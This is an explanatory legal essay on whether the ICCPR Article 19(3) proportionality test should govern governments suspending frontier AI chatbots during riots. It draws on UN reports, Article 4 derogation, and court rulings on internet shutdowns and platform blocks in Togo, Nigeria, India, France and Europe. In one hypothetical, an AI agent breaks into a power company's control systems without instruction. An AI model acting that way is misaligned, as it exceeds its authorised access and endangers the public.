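# Should the Article 19(3) proportionality test govern emergency suspension of frontier AI services during unrest?

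## What is the Article 19(3) test, and what does it mean to suspend an AI service?

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a 1966 treaty, protects opinion and expression. Its third paragraph sets the conditions under which a state may restrict expression. Lawyers worked out how those conditions apply to newspapers, posters and speeches, and later to the internet. Whether they should also govern AI systems is a newer question.

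Suppose that on the third night of riots in several cities, officials see screenshots of a chatbot helping someone word a call to gather outside a police station. Millions of people in the country use the same chatbot, most for work or school, and some that night to find out which streets are safe. The interior minister considers ordering the provider to switch it off until things calm down. This would be a suspension, which is a temporary stop to a model's operation or to some or all users' access to it. The chatbot is a frontier AI service, meaning access to one of the most capable models, which runs on the computers of its provider or a cloud company. If Article 19(3) governs the decision, the minister needs a law that provides for such an order, a permitted aim, and proof that nothing milder would achieve that aim. Otherwise, the limits are those in the country's own emergency powers.

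### What Article 19 protects

Article 19(1) gives everyone the right to hold opinions without interference and allows no exceptions. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, wrote the standard guide to the article, *General comment No. 34* (2011). It says that no state of emergency can ever make it necessary to set this right aside. Even during unrest, a government may not punish a person for an opinion or force one on them.

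Paragraph 2 protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all ...". It therefore protects people who ask for information as well as those who publish it, which matters for a chatbot because most users are asking. The right applies "regardless of frontiers", so someone in a country experiencing unrest may receive information from a server in another. The paragraph lists speech, writing, print and art, then adds "any other media of his choice", so it is not limited to the media it names.

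La Rue (2011), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, thought the drafters had the foresight to use that open wording to accommodate technologies that did not yet exist. Frank La Rue was then the Special Rapporteur, the independent expert the UN Human Rights Council appoints to report on freedom of opinion and expression. He had the internet in mind, and judged that cutting people off from it is disproportionate whatever the justification. It is less clear that using an AI model counts as seeking or receiving information in the same sense.

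### The three conditions

Paragraph 3 allows restrictions on expression, but never on opinion, if they pass what lawyers call the three-part test. La Rue stressed that the parts are cumulative, so an order that fails any one of them breaches the treaty.

**Legality.** The restriction must rest on a law that is accessible to the public and precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it. The UN Human Rights Committee adds that the law may not give officials "unfettered discretion". If a statute lets the interior minister suspend any digital service at will, an order under it fails this requirement, however bad the riots are, because nobody could have foreseen when the order would come or what it would cover. A phoned instruction to suspend the service, with no statutory basis, fails even more clearly.

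**Legitimate aim.** Article 19(3) permits restrictions only to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, or public health or morals. A government therefore cannot suspend a service to shield a domestic AI company from a foreign rival, or only because the chatbot's answers criticise the government. On the third night the minister would cite public order, and a carefully worded suspension order will usually meet this condition. But citing a listed aim is not enough by itself. In *Sohn v. Republic of Korea* (1994), the Committee rejected national security as a ground for restricting a statement that supported a labour dispute.

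**Necessity and proportionality.** Most of the argument is about this part of the test. The measure must be capable of achieving its aim, it must be the least intrusive of those that might achieve it, and its harm to expression must not outweigh the interest it protects. Political debate carries great weight in that balance. The Committee gives the example of a state that bans commercial advertising in one language to protect the language of a particular community. The ban is unnecessary if the state could protect that language without restricting expression. In *Ross v. Canada*, by contrast, a teacher had published material hostile to a religious community, and the Committee accepted the school's decision to move the teacher to a non-teaching post to protect children of that faith. That measure affected one person in one role. A nationwide switch-off of a chatbot looks much more like the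 advertising ban, and the Committee regards generic bans on the operation of particular sites and systems as incompatible with paragraph 3.

The state bears the burden of proof throughout. It must show the legal basis and describe the threat "in specific and individualized fashion", with a "direct and immediate connection" between the expression and the threat. The Committee does not grant a "margin of appreciation", the leeway that some courts, notably the European Court of Human Rights, allow national authorities in judging their own circumstances. So the minister would need evidence that this chatbot's answers are contributing to this violence. A few screenshots might establish that for a few users, but not for the millions who use the chatbot for unrelated things such as homework.

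La Rue added that the body applying the law should be independent of political and commercial influence, a requirement the text of Article 19 does not spell out. A minister acting alone would not meet it. La Rue also said that people should be able to challenge the body's decisions and obtain a remedy.

### Who interprets the treaty, and whom it binds

The Covenant legally binds the states that ratify it. According to the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, an introduction in the organisation's legal library, the drafters agreed from the outset that the Universal Declaration of 1948 needed the "hard legal form" of a treaty. But the details of the three-part test come largely from general comments, which have weaker legal status. The British government wrote in its *Observations on General Comment No. 24 (52)* of 1995 that general comments "are not legally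 binding", though they "command great respect". Coliver, in *Article 19*, was more hopeful and expected *General comment No. 34* to carry strong weight before courts and tribunals. Both views can be right, since a judge may rely heavily on the Committee's reading and remain free to depart from it. A Special Rapporteur's report has less formal standing than a general comment because it gives one expert's view.

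The Dutch Treaty Database's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* lists 175 parties, but neither the Committee nor the Special Rapporteur can compel a government to restore a service. The Committee can hear individuals' complaints only against states that have joined a separate Optional Protocol, and its findings lack the force of a court judgment. Enforceable orders come from national courts, or from regional courts that apply their own treaties, so Article 19(3) constrains some governments more than others.

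The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 and made no reservation to Article 19. Its *Reservations and Declarations* state that Articles 1 to 27 are "not self-executing", so nobody can enforce Article 19 directly in an American court unless Congress has legislated to give it effect. A further declaration cites Article 19(3) and commits the country to following its own Constitution whenever it restricts expression. This was meant to protect expression, since the same declaration urges all states to avoid restrictions even where the Covenant would permit them. In practice, an American company challenging a suspension order on free-speech grounds would plead the First Amendment. The UN Treaty Collection's *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* shows that the United States has also stayed out of the complaints procedure. The country has recently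 distanced itself further from UN scrutiny. Foulkes (2026), in *U.S. boycotts U.N. human rights review for second year running*, reported its absence from a Human Rights Council review, which is separate from the Covenant's own monitoring.

The United Kingdom ratified in 1976, also without a reservation to Article 19, but Parliament has never made the Covenant part of domestic law. UN Geneva (2008) reported that the Committee's chair hoped it would. In 2024 the Committee again urged the British government to withdraw several reservations on other articles, and Human Rights Tracker's *ICCPR concluding observations 2024, paragraph 7* includes a call to join the complaints procedure. British judges apply the free-expression article of the European Convention on Human Rights, which has a similar test and does allow a margin of appreciation.

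All 27 EU member states are parties to the treaty and accept individual complaints, so a user in Poland or Germany could eventually bring an AI suspension before the Committee. Eight of them attached reservations or declarations to Article 19, according to the Centre for Civil and Political Rights' *Reservations and declarations made by State parties* (2017). Most of these tie the article to the European Convention or preserve the licensing of broadcasters, and would do little to help a government that wanted to stop a chatbot. A French reservation on emergencies, attached to a different article, might help. Under it, the treaty's limits on emergency measures cannot restrict the president's constitutional power to take the measures that circumstances require.

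China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, so the test does not bind it as treaty law on the mainland. The Covenant does apply in Hong Kong and Macao.

A state bound by the treaty has one formal way to loosen its duties. Article 4 lets it derogate, or temporarily depart, from some obligations during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. It must notify the other states that are party to the treaty. When Armenia declared martial law in September 2020, during the fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, it gave notice that it was derogating from Article 19 among others, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. A few months earlier, during the pandemic, it had derogated from the articles on liberty, movement and assembly, but not from Article 19. Unrest can also lead a state to derogate. The United Kingdom once listed Article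 19(2) in a derogation that covered powers to prevent "outbreaks of public disorder". But three nights of riots do not obviously threaten the life of a nation, and a government that has not derogated must still meet the ordinary Article 19(3) test.

### How a hosted model reaches its users, and where access can stop

A chatbot app does very little of the computing needed to answer its user. The model consists of weights, the numbers fixed by training, which the provider loads onto specialised chips in data centres that may be in another country. Running the model is called inference. The user's message is converted into a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), the chips calculate how likely each possible next token is, the system picks one and adds it to the sequence, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Software sends requests to the model through an application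 programming interface (API). Many outside businesses build products on the same API, so a clinic's translation tool and a bank's help desk may depend on the model that the rioters are using. An account ties each request to a person or a company.

Someone can stop access at any of these points, with very different results.

| Where access stops | Who can act | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The provider | Chosen individuals, or everyone who appears to be in one country |
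| App or website | The provider, an app store, or internet companies that block the address | Ordinary users in the country, except those who get round the block; products built on the API may keep working |
| API | The provider or a cloud company | Businesses that built on the model, and their customers |
| Inference | The provider or the cloud company that runs the chips | Potentially every user of that model, in every country |
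| Weights | Whoever holds the files | Everyone who relies on those copies |

None of this works on an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run them on suitable hardware. The developer can close its own service but cannot switch off every copy.

In a network shutdown, by contrast, an internet provider disconnects an area or a whole population from the internet or mobile data, so messages, maps, banking and news all stop working at the same time. In a service block, it denies access to one site or app and leaves the rest available. In both cases, the provider's equipment and staff are usually inside the country, where the government can easily enforce an order. Encryption generally prevents the provider from seeing what a customer asks a chatbot, so it can do little except block the chatbot entirely or leave it alone.

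The AI provider can be far more selective. It processes the requests and knows which account sent them, so it can act against one user or one kind of request. These narrower options make a total switch-off harder to defend as the least intrusive measure. But the provider can also withdraw a model worldwide with one decision, which no local internet company can do, and this would cut off people in countries with no unrest. If the provider is based abroad, it may refuse to act, and the government would again have to ask its own internet companies for a block.

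### A tool in people's hands, or a danger in itself

So far the minister has worried about what people might do with the chatbot. Rioters might use it to write calls to violence, fake a video of a police killing, or look up how to make a petrol bomb. In these cases the AI is a tool, and the harm comes from what people ask it for and what they say and do with its answers. The three-part test was made for such cases. It requires a link between some expression and some threat, and here there is expression to examine.

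An AI system could also cause the harm itself. Suppose that during the same riots an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into a power company's control systems without anyone having told it to. The unrest may make the damage worse or harder to repair, but no rioter's speech caused it, so it makes little sense to ask for a connection between the expression and the threat. A suspension would still silence the same millions of users, so their interests should carry the same weight as before.

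During unrest, it can be hard to tell whether people are misusing an AI service or the service is malfunctioning. For example, a flood of false reports might come from a group using a chatbot or from a malfunctioning agent. A government that could not justify restricting speech has an obvious reason to call the problem a malfunction. A suspension order should therefore specify which danger it addresses, because each requires different evidence.

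## Did the UN rule out every internet shutdown?

La Rue issued his report in May 2011, a few months after protests had broken out across the Middle East and North Africa. He described a trend he called "just-in-time" blocking, in which governments block opposition websites, independent news outlets and networks such as Twitter and Facebook during elections, unrest or sensitive anniversaries. Several governments in the region had just done this, and Egypt's government went further by disconnecting its users from the internet entirely.

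La Rue was also "deeply concerned" by talk of a centralised "on/off" control over internet traffic. In the same paragraph he discussed France's "three-strikes" law and Britain's Digital Economy Act 2010, under which individuals who infringed copyright could eventually lose their connections.

He found that cutting off users' internet access is disproportionate "regardless of the justification provided", including copyright infringement, and therefore violates Article 19(3). He also called on all states to maintain internet access at all times, "including during times of political unrest".

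If the same finding applied to AI services, the interior minister would have an answer before anyone examined the evidence from the riots. So it matters how absolute the finding is and whether it covers more than internet access.

### A case-by-case test with a blanket result

The finding is odd on its face, because proportionality compares the harm a measure does with the reason for it, and calling a measure disproportionate whatever the reason seems to skip that comparison.

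The proportionality test could still support a ban on all internet shutdowns. If every disconnection silences a large amount of lawful expression along with the harmful part, and the state always has a narrower option, such as removing a post or arresting its author, then disconnection always fails the least-intrusive requirement and the test need not be repeated for each new riot. On this reading, La Rue applied the test once, to all disconnections, and reported the result. His standard for national security cases supports the same conclusion. A government may restrict expression on that ground only if the speaker intends to incite imminent violence, the words are likely to incite it, and the connection between the words and the violence is direct and immediate. Very little of what people in a disconnected city would have said that day meets this standard.

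La Rue repeated this position on 1 June 2011 in a joint declaration with the free-expression rapporteurs of three regional organisations. They declared that shutting down the internet for whole populations or segments of the public "can never be justified, including on public order or national security grounds", as quoted by the media-law blog Inforrm.

The weak point is the assumption that a narrower measure always exists, an empirical claim that may occasionally be false. If police believe that a bomber is about to trigger a device over mobile data, they may have no better option than to cut the data around one railway station for an hour. La Rue did not discuss a case like this. He wrote only a few sentences about crisis shutdowns and never applied the three conditions to one step by step.

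A softer reading treats the finding as a strong presumption against shutdowns, which a government could rebut in theory but almost never will. In 2022 Michelle Bachelet, then UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in remarks carried by Scoop's *Internet Shutdowns* that the costs of a shutdown "virtually always exceed any hoped for benefit". Britain's delegate had similarly said, when La Rue presented his report, that states should interfere only in exceptional situations. This reading is easier to defend than an absolute rule, but the word "regardless" in the finding gives it little support.

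La Rue most likely meant a rule derived from the proportionality test, even if the presumption is the easiest version to defend in hard cases. He may instead have been thinking mainly about copyright. The heading above his conclusion mentions intellectual property and no other ground, and the only laws he specifically asked states to repeal or amend were copyright laws. *UN Expert* (Saez, 2011) reported the finding under a subheading about intellectual property and quoted Sweden's delegate, who welcomed the principle that cutting off users "was never a proportionate sanction". States impose sanctions on offenders, and a rule about punishing offenders would offer little guidance on shutdowns during violent unrest. But La Rue wrote "including" copyright, which implies other grounds, and he went straight on to political unrest. The UN's human rights office has since cited the paragraph as a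 statement that Article 19(3) cannot justify shutdowns.

He was less strict about some other online restrictions. He accepted that a state may block child sexual abuse material if the law is precise and an independent tribunal or regulator supervises the blocking. So he was willing to judge the removal of particular content case by case, but he rejected cutting off the connection itself in every case. Switching off a chatbot fits neither category well. Its users keep their messages, news sites and search engines, so they are not silenced as Egyptians were. But the order is not limited to particular content either, since it blocks tax advice as well as instructions for making petrol bombs.

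### Why the medium matters

La Rue thought that limits acceptable for older media are often unacceptable online, and he gave three examples. Someone defamed online can reply at once, so penalties designed for print may be excessive. Parents and schools can install filters, so the state has less reason to block material unsuitable for children. And states license broadcasters because frequencies are limited, whereas the internet has room for an essentially unlimited number of users.

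Each example depends on a feature of the technology. Together these features made the internet harder to restrict than television, but a newer medium will not necessarily be harder to restrict than the one before. One reason to allow more restriction of chatbots is that a person defamed in a private conversation never sees the answer and cannot reply to it. But the provider can refuse a dangerous request and answer everything else, which is a reason to allow less restriction. The chips that run the model are scarce, much as broadcast frequencies were, but companies own them, so the state has no public resource to share out.

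So under La Rue's method, anyone who wants to apply the 2011 finding to AI has to argue from the characteristics of AI services. The method does not determine whether that argument succeeds.

### What later UN bodies did with the rule

The fullest UN treatment of the subject is *Internet shutdowns* (2022), a report by the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR). The report uses "shutdown" broadly, to cover cutting connectivity, slowing it until it is useless, and obstructing services people need for interactive communication, such as social media and messaging.

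Within that broad class, OHCHR kept La Rue's absolute rule only for blanket shutdowns of whole networks, which it said "can never be justified". It returned to case-by-case review for targeted shutdowns of a single communications service. These might be justified, but only in the most exceptional circumstances, as a last resort, when no other means would prevent the harm.

OHCHR urged states to refrain from shutdowns of every kind. For any state that goes ahead anyway, it repeated the three-part test and spelled out that a shutdown must be as narrow as possible in duration, area, and the networks and services it touches. It then added three procedural requirements:

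- A court or another independent adjudicator must authorise it beforehand.
- The state must tell the public and the providers in advance, and explain the legal basis, scope and duration.
- People who lose access must have real means of redress, including a timely court ruling on legality even after service returns.

These additions would most constrain a minister facing a third night of riots, because they require a judge's approval and a public announcement before any shutdown. OHCHR applied its conditions to "any" shutdown after saying that no state should ever impose a blanket one, which is a little awkward. The sensible explanation is that OHCHR expected some governments to ignore the prohibition and wanted to constrain them too.

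It is unclear whether OHCHR's approach covers chatbots, because asking a model for help is not obviously interactive communication in the way that using social media or messaging is. But OHCHR added that the definition of a shutdown must change as the technology for disrupting online space develops, so it did not mean the list of services to stay fixed.

The Human Rights Committee also hardened its position in its 2020 general comment on peaceful assembly. According to OHCHR, it told states not to block or hinder internet connectivity in relation to peaceful assemblies. It added that a state cannot invoke national security when its own suppression of human rights caused security to deteriorate. If some people march peacefully while others burn cars in the same district, the rule protects the marchers' connection, and the government cannot disconnect the district without cutting them off too.

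The Human Rights Council, where governments vote, has been more cautious. Its 2016 resolution condemned measures to prevent or disrupt access to information online "in violation of international human rights law", according to ITPro's *UN passes resolution condemning internet shutdowns*. The resolution is not binding, and its wording lets a government argue that its own shutdown complied with that law. The draft of the October 2024 resolution, the Council's *Promotion, protection and enjoyment of human rights on the Internet* (2024), is similarly qualified. It condemns shutdowns that "intentionally and arbitrarily" prevent access, so a government could argue that its shutdown was not arbitrary.

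In July 2026 the Council came closer to a flat prohibition. The draft of its disinformation resolution, *Role of States in countering the negative impact of disinformation* (UN Human Rights Council, 2026), condemns without either qualification the use of shutdowns to block information, "including as a means of countering disinformation". But the condemnation is in the preamble, not the numbered paragraphs. The Council also adopted a resolution on freedom of expression that month. According to Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution* (2026), it condemned shutdowns, platform blocking and throttling, and also asked governments to keep their security and public-order measures lawful, legitimate, necessary and proportionate. The states on the Council have therefore condemned shutdowns in increasingly strong terms while keeping the proportionality test.

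The disinformation draft also calls on all states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. It has no comparable sentence about the internet. A government might quote this passage to support suspending an AI service, but that would read too much into the text, which calls on states to stop using certain systems and gives them no power to stop everyone else from using them.

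### Two courts in 2020

Courts that have heard challenges to shutdowns have mostly asked whether the government had the right to impose that particular shutdown, and have avoided La Rue's question.

Togo cut the internet in September 2017, during protests against the government. Seven organisations and a journalist sued in the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). The Special Rapporteur argued in a brief that the court could properly apply the Covenant (Freedex, *Amnesty International et.al v. Togo*, 2020). The court found a violation of freedom of expression (ECOWAS Court, *Amnesty International Togo and the Togolese Republic*, 2020). *Landmark Judgment*, by Media Defence, which helped represent the plaintiffs, reports that the court also awarded damages, told Togo not to shut the internet down again, and ordered it to adopt a legal framework that protects expression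 to international standards.

The ECOWAS Court ordered Togo not to repeat the shutdown, but its reasoning did not rule out every shutdown. Togo had pleaded national security and lost because it could not point to a national law that allowed the shutdown. A government that loses on those grounds can try to pass such a law. According to Access Now's *ECOWAS Togo court decision*, Togo's government had already given instructions for a bill that would let it shut down the internet at will, with no judicial oversight. That law would still fail the legality condition, but a more careful one might meet it, and the court would then have to decide whether the shutdown was necessary. The Togo ruling is therefore consistent with case-by-case review. The court has since also found against Senegal over shutdowns of the internet and social media in June and July 2023.

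India's Supreme Court was more explicit in *Anuradha Bhasin versus Union of India and Ors* (2020), which the editor Anuradha Bhasin brought after the central government cut communications in Jammu and Kashmir in August 2019. The court applied the Indian constitution, whose free-speech article is also numbered 19, and held that it protects expression over the internet. But according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's summary, *Anuradha Bhasin v Union of India & Ors* (2020), the court also accepted that a government may impose even a complete shutdown if it is not permanent and meets the tests of necessity and proportionality. This departs directly from La Rue, who would have condemned such an order without applying those tests.

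The court ruled that India's 2017 telecom rules do not allow indefinite internet suspensions and required the government to publish its suspension orders, according to directions reprinted by Tax Management India. But The Leaflet reported that, after five months of shutdown in Kashmir, the judges did not declare it illegal and sent the orders to a review committee. Critics told OHCHR that the review mechanism lacks independence from the executive.

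Proportionality review has not made shutdowns rare in India since the judgment. Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation listed shutdowns across the country's 28 states in the three years after the ruling. They drew on more than 70 interviews and found that people who rely on government welfare programmes were among the worst affected. Indian authorities imposed another 65 shutdowns in 2025. There might have been more without the ruling, but local officials evidently still find the power easy to use.

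Other national courts have ruled both for and against shutdowns. OHCHR lists a Zimbabwean ruling that restored access during a shutdown, and judgments against shutdowns in Pakistan and Indonesia that higher courts later overturned.

### How common shutdowns are

The usual source for global figures is Access Now, a digital-rights organisation that counts shutdowns with a coalition of other groups. It counted 289 in 2023 and 304 in 2024. Its report *When repression meets resistance* (2026) records 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the highest total since the count began in 2016. Myanmar accounted for 95, Pakistan 20 and Iran 11. The Wire (2026) names the United States and Lithuania among seven countries listed for the first time.

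Shutdowns are also lasting longer. At the start of 2026, 75 were continuing from the previous year, up from 54 a year earlier.

Access Now's totals count platform blocks together with network shutdowns, and an event in one town counts as much as a nationwide blackout. The coalition has so far logged 20 shutdowns by Russian authorities in 2025, but it says the real number of disruptions there may be in the hundreds or thousands. UNESCO's figure, which UN Geneva (2026) reported as at least 300 incidents over two years, is about half the sum of Access Now's annual counts and looks more like the total for a single year.

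Armed conflict triggered the most shutdowns in 2025, with 125 cases, but unrest remains a common trigger. OHCHR reports that 225 of the 931 shutdowns the coalition recorded between 2016 and 2021 came during public demonstrations. Iran imposed a nationwide shutdown during the protests that began on 28 December 2025, and the Human Rights Council criticised it at a special session, according to UN Watch's *The situation of human rights in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

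The most relevant figure for the legal question may be that in 228 of those 931 cases, nobody outside government knew of any official justification. A state that gives no reason cannot meet its burden of proof under Article 19(3), so those shutdowns fail the ordinary test and no absolute rule is needed to condemn them. The choice between La Rue's approach and the Indian court's matters only when a government has a law, states its reasons and faces a real emergency. Whether shutdowns calm violence is a separate, empirical question.

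### Could a government set Article 19 aside?

A government facing such an emergency might try to derogate under Article 4. The article lists some rights that a government cannot suspend even in an emergency, including the right to life and freedom from torture. Freedom of expression is not on the list. The government must officially proclaim the emergency, and it may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race or religion.

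The Human Rights Committee said in its general comment No. 29 of 2001 that not every disturbance or catastrophe counts as a threat to the life of the nation. One of its examples, a mass demonstration that includes instances of violence, is close to the minister's situation. A state that derogates in response must show that the situation threatens the nation's life and strictly requires each measure it takes. The Committee thought ordinary powers to restrict movement and assembly would generally be enough.

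The Siracusa Principles give a fuller definition. Legal experts drew them up in 1984, and lawyers often rely on them, although they are not binding. Under the principles, the danger must affect the whole population and all or part of the territory. It must also threaten people's physical safety, the country's independence or territory, or the basic functioning of the institutions that protect rights. Internal unrest that falls short of a grave and imminent threat does not qualify, and fear of a potential danger cannot justify a measure.

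The minister's riots would normally fall well below this threshold, but riots that drove police off the streets nationwide and closed the courts and hospitals could reach it.

Even then, derogation would help the minister less than it seems to. The phrase "strictly required" limits how long a measure lasts, where it applies and what it covers, and the Committee reads it as reflecting the same principle of proportionality that governs ordinary restrictions. A valid derogation would, however, remove the basis for La Rue's absolute finding, which rests on Article 19(3). A state that has lawfully derogated from Article 19 has to justify itself under Article 4 instead, where it could at least argue for a nationwide cut-off. To suspend a chatbot on this basis, the minister would have to show that the emergency strictly requires the suspension, which is much harder than showing that an emergency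 exists.

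## May a government block a single online service during riots?

A government that cannot justify disconnecting a whole country may still want to block the one service it blames for the violence. Blocking one service is more like suspending a chatbot than a network shutdown is, because people keep the rest of the internet and can switch to a rival service. The block harms expression less than a shutdown, so the state has a better chance of justifying it. But it may also achieve less, because rioters can switch too.

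The Conseil d'État (2025), France's highest administrative court, has ruled on a block of this kind.

### TikTok in New Caledonia

New Caledonia is a French territory in the Pacific whose roughly 270,000 inhabitants have long disagreed about whether to leave France. Under a 1998 agreement, only long-standing residents and their descendants could vote for the local parliament. In May 2024 the National Assembly in Paris passed a bill to widen this electorate, which would have changed the share of voters who were indigenous Kanaks (Marie Laur, *The (TikTok) Ban Is Dead, Long Live the Ban*, Verfassungsblog, 2025).

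Riots began on 13 May. Armed groups put up roadblocks and attacked people who tried to pass, rioters destroyed public buildings, and prisoners in the capital, Nouméa, mutinied. By 23 May six people had died and more than 170 had been injured, according to the Conseil d'État's first order on the case (2024).

Prime Minister Gabriel Attal decided on 14 May to block TikTok throughout the territory, and the local post and telecoms office helped carry out the block. A state of emergency took effect the next day. After riots in mainland France in 2023, President Emmanuel Macron had already told mayors, speaking of social networks, that the government might need to be able to "regulate or cut them off", The Local reported.

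The government published no written decision, and its reasons changed. On 16 May Attal's office told a news site that foreign countries were feeding disinformation to TikTok and that rioters were relaying it. The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net quoted this statement in its application to annul the block, *Requête introductive d'instance* (2024). In court, the government argued instead that TikTok had helped rioters organise violence.

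The evidence for that was in dispute. According to La Quadrature du Net's *TikTok censorship in New Caledonia*, the government produced only screenshots of lawful videos denouncing police violence and civilian militias. The group also reports that officials said they chose TikTok because its users were young, like the rioters. This is one side's account, but the Ligue des droits de l'homme, a human-rights organisation, described the screenshots in similar terms. It added that the government had not first asked TikTok to remove content that incited violence.

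Both groups asked for an urgent order to restore access. The judge refused on 23 May without deciding whether the block was lawful. The Conseil d'État's *TikTok in New Caledonia* gives the reasons: the applicants had not shown that the block had immediate and concrete consequences for them, every other social network and news outlet remained available, and the government had promised to lift the block once order returned. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judge also considered the government's statement that the block had helped to calm the unrest. La Quadrature du Net objected that the judge had asked for no proof of this.

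Attal lifted the block on 29 May, after the state of emergency had ended. Ten months later, on 1 April 2025, the court annulled the decision to impose it.

### Exceptional circumstances

France's 1955 law on states of emergency already allowed the interior minister to block an online service that incites or glorifies terrorism. The government did not accuse TikTok of that, so it relied on "exceptional circumstances", a doctrine that French administrative judges developed during the First World War. In *Heyriès* (1918), they accepted that wartime conditions had allowed the president to suspend the application of a law.

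In its modern form, the doctrine covers events that obstruct government, immediately endanger public health or access to essential services, or cause particularly serious public disorder. Officials may then exceed their normal powers if they cannot deal with the situation under the existing rules. Each measure must be indispensable, and judges can review it afterwards.

The challengers argued that the 1955 law left no room for a block on other grounds. The court disagreed. It held that the government may use the doctrine during a state of emergency if neither emergency law nor ordinary law offers a measure that would work. For a complete block of an online service, Conseil d'État's *In exceptional circumstances, the government may temporarily suspend access* lists three conditions:

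1. The block must be essential for dealing with particularly serious events.
2. No technical alternative that restricts rights less may be immediately available.
3. The block may last only as long as the authorities need to find such an alternative and put it in place.

The court accepted that the riots were exceptional. It also found that people had used TikTok to spread content inciting violence, that the platform's algorithms had spread it very quickly, and that no other technical means was immediately available. Attal could therefore have ordered a temporary block. But he had ordered a total block of indefinite length, tied only to the continuing disorder, without requiring it to end once milder measures became possible. As a milder measure, the court suggested blocking some of TikTok's functions, with the company's help if necessary. It held that the block restricted expression disproportionately.

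Under the third condition, which adds to the ordinary least-intrusive requirement, a block that is lawful on the first night can become unlawful a few days later, even if the riots are just as bad, because the government has had time to arrange a narrower measure.

The court was less demanding about evidence. It did not describe a single inciting video, although the UN Human Rights Committee requires states to be specific when they demonstrate a threat. A future government could avoid Attal's mistake by including an end date and a duty to look for alternatives in its order. heise online's *Without a law* concludes that the block would have been permissible without that error, and Laur thinks the judgment limits the length of future bans but does not prevent them.

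### Can judges supply the law?

La Quadrature du Net's more basic objection was that Article 19(3) permits only restrictions "provided by law", and no statute allowed the prime minister to block TikTok for these reasons. The Conseil d'État answered that well-established case law made the doctrine a sufficiently foreseeable legal basis.

This answer is partly right. The UN Human Rights Committee refuses to accept restrictions based on traditional or religious customary law, but it allows states to punish contempt of court, an offence that judges in common-law countries largely developed. Law made by judges can therefore count as law. But the French doctrine is vague, since it lets officials take any measure that the needs of the moment make indispensable. Laur points out that judges had rarely used it since the Second World War. A TikTok user in Nouméa who looked up the law in May 2024 would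 have found a statute about terrorism and had little reason to expect a block on other grounds. The 2025 judgment now sets out conditions that anyone can read, so the court's argument is stronger for future blocks than for the 2024 one.

The ECOWAS Court was stricter with Nigeria. On 4 June 2021 the Nigerian government suspended Twitter, which had flagged a post by President Muhammadu Buhari as a breach of its rules. The government said the platform was undermining the country's "corporate existence", and later told the court that a separatist leader was using Twitter. The attorney general ordered the prosecution of people who defied the ban, but later that month the court ordered Nigeria to stop prosecuting Twitter users (JURIST, 2021). The government lifted the ban after seven months, according to Access Now (2022), before the court gave judgment in July 2022.

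The court found a violation of Article 19 of the ICCPR because Nigeria could not point to a statute or court order that authorised the suspension. The judges said that any limit must be "expressly and specifically provided for by legislation", as quoted in Chima's *SERAP & Ors. v Federal Republic of Nigeria (2022)*. The court refused to award damages because the applicants had not proved their losses, but it ordered Nigeria not to repeat the ban and, according to Media Defence's *Judgment*, to adopt a legal framework that meets human-rights standards.

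The French doctrine would fail that test, since no French legislation expressly allows the government to block a service to deal with riots. The two courts may disagree less than they seem to, because Nigeria offered no legal basis and the ECOWAS judges never had to consider a century of case law. Even so, a minister in a country without a similar doctrine would need a statute.

### Lawful content behind the block

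The European Court of Human Rights has objected to blocks mainly because they remove lawful material along with the unlawful. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the authorities had blocked all of Google Sites, a hosting platform, because of one website, which made the applicant's unrelated site inaccessible. The court found that the order had arbitrary effects, according to Media Defence's *Ahmet Yildirim v Turkey*. It also found violations in *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015), where the authorities had blocked all of YouTube, and in *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), where Russian authorities had blocked an IP address to stop one website and cut off the applicant's site, which shared the address.

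The European Court of Human Rights repeated in a more recent case, *Boyarov and Others v. Ukraine* (2026), that blocking an entire website is an "extreme measure" comparable to banning a newspaper or television station. But it rejected all four complaints, which concerned Ukraine's block, beginning in 2017, of VKontakte and other Russian online services. One applicant had not pursued his case to Ukraine's Supreme Court. Two others had not shown that they used the services for more than private communication, which the court did not consider part of freedom of expression. The fourth, a lawyer, had continued to use the blocked sites through a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location, and could not show that the sites offered him anything unique.

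The court said that the war might require exceptional policy choices, but it did not decide whether the block was proportionate. Interfax-Ukraine's *ECHR decision on legality of blocking Russian social networks* (2026) reports that Petro Poroshenko, a former Ukrainian president, still cited the decision as an argument for banning Telegram.

*Boyarov* makes it harder to challenge a chatbot block in Europe, because most chatbot conversations are private and several companies offer similar products. In *Cengiz*, by contrast, the judges treated YouTube as unique, partly because people used it to share political material that traditional media ignored. Similar products may not fully replace a blocked one, though. According to the *Report on freedom of expression, prohibition of hate speech*, which concerns election campaigns, access to other platforms "is not necessarily a valid alternative".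 A student with months of notes in one chatbot account, for example, loses more than a casual user who can open another app.

### What "content-specific" could mean for a chatbot

In paragraph 43 of *General comment No. 34*, the UN Human Rights Committee addresses restrictions on websites, blogs and any other electronic "information dissemination system", as well as services that support them, such as search engines. The Committee states that these restrictions "generally should be content-specific" and that "generic bans on the operation of certain sites and systems" are incompatible with Article 19(3).

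The word "generally" softens only the first of these rules. Read literally, the second forbids even a short block of all of TikTok, so the French court should have annulled Attal's decision regardless of how long the block lasted. The court did not discuss the paragraph. During a brief interruption, users lose the same lawful material as they would under a ban, though the court might have replied that such an interruption is not a "ban".

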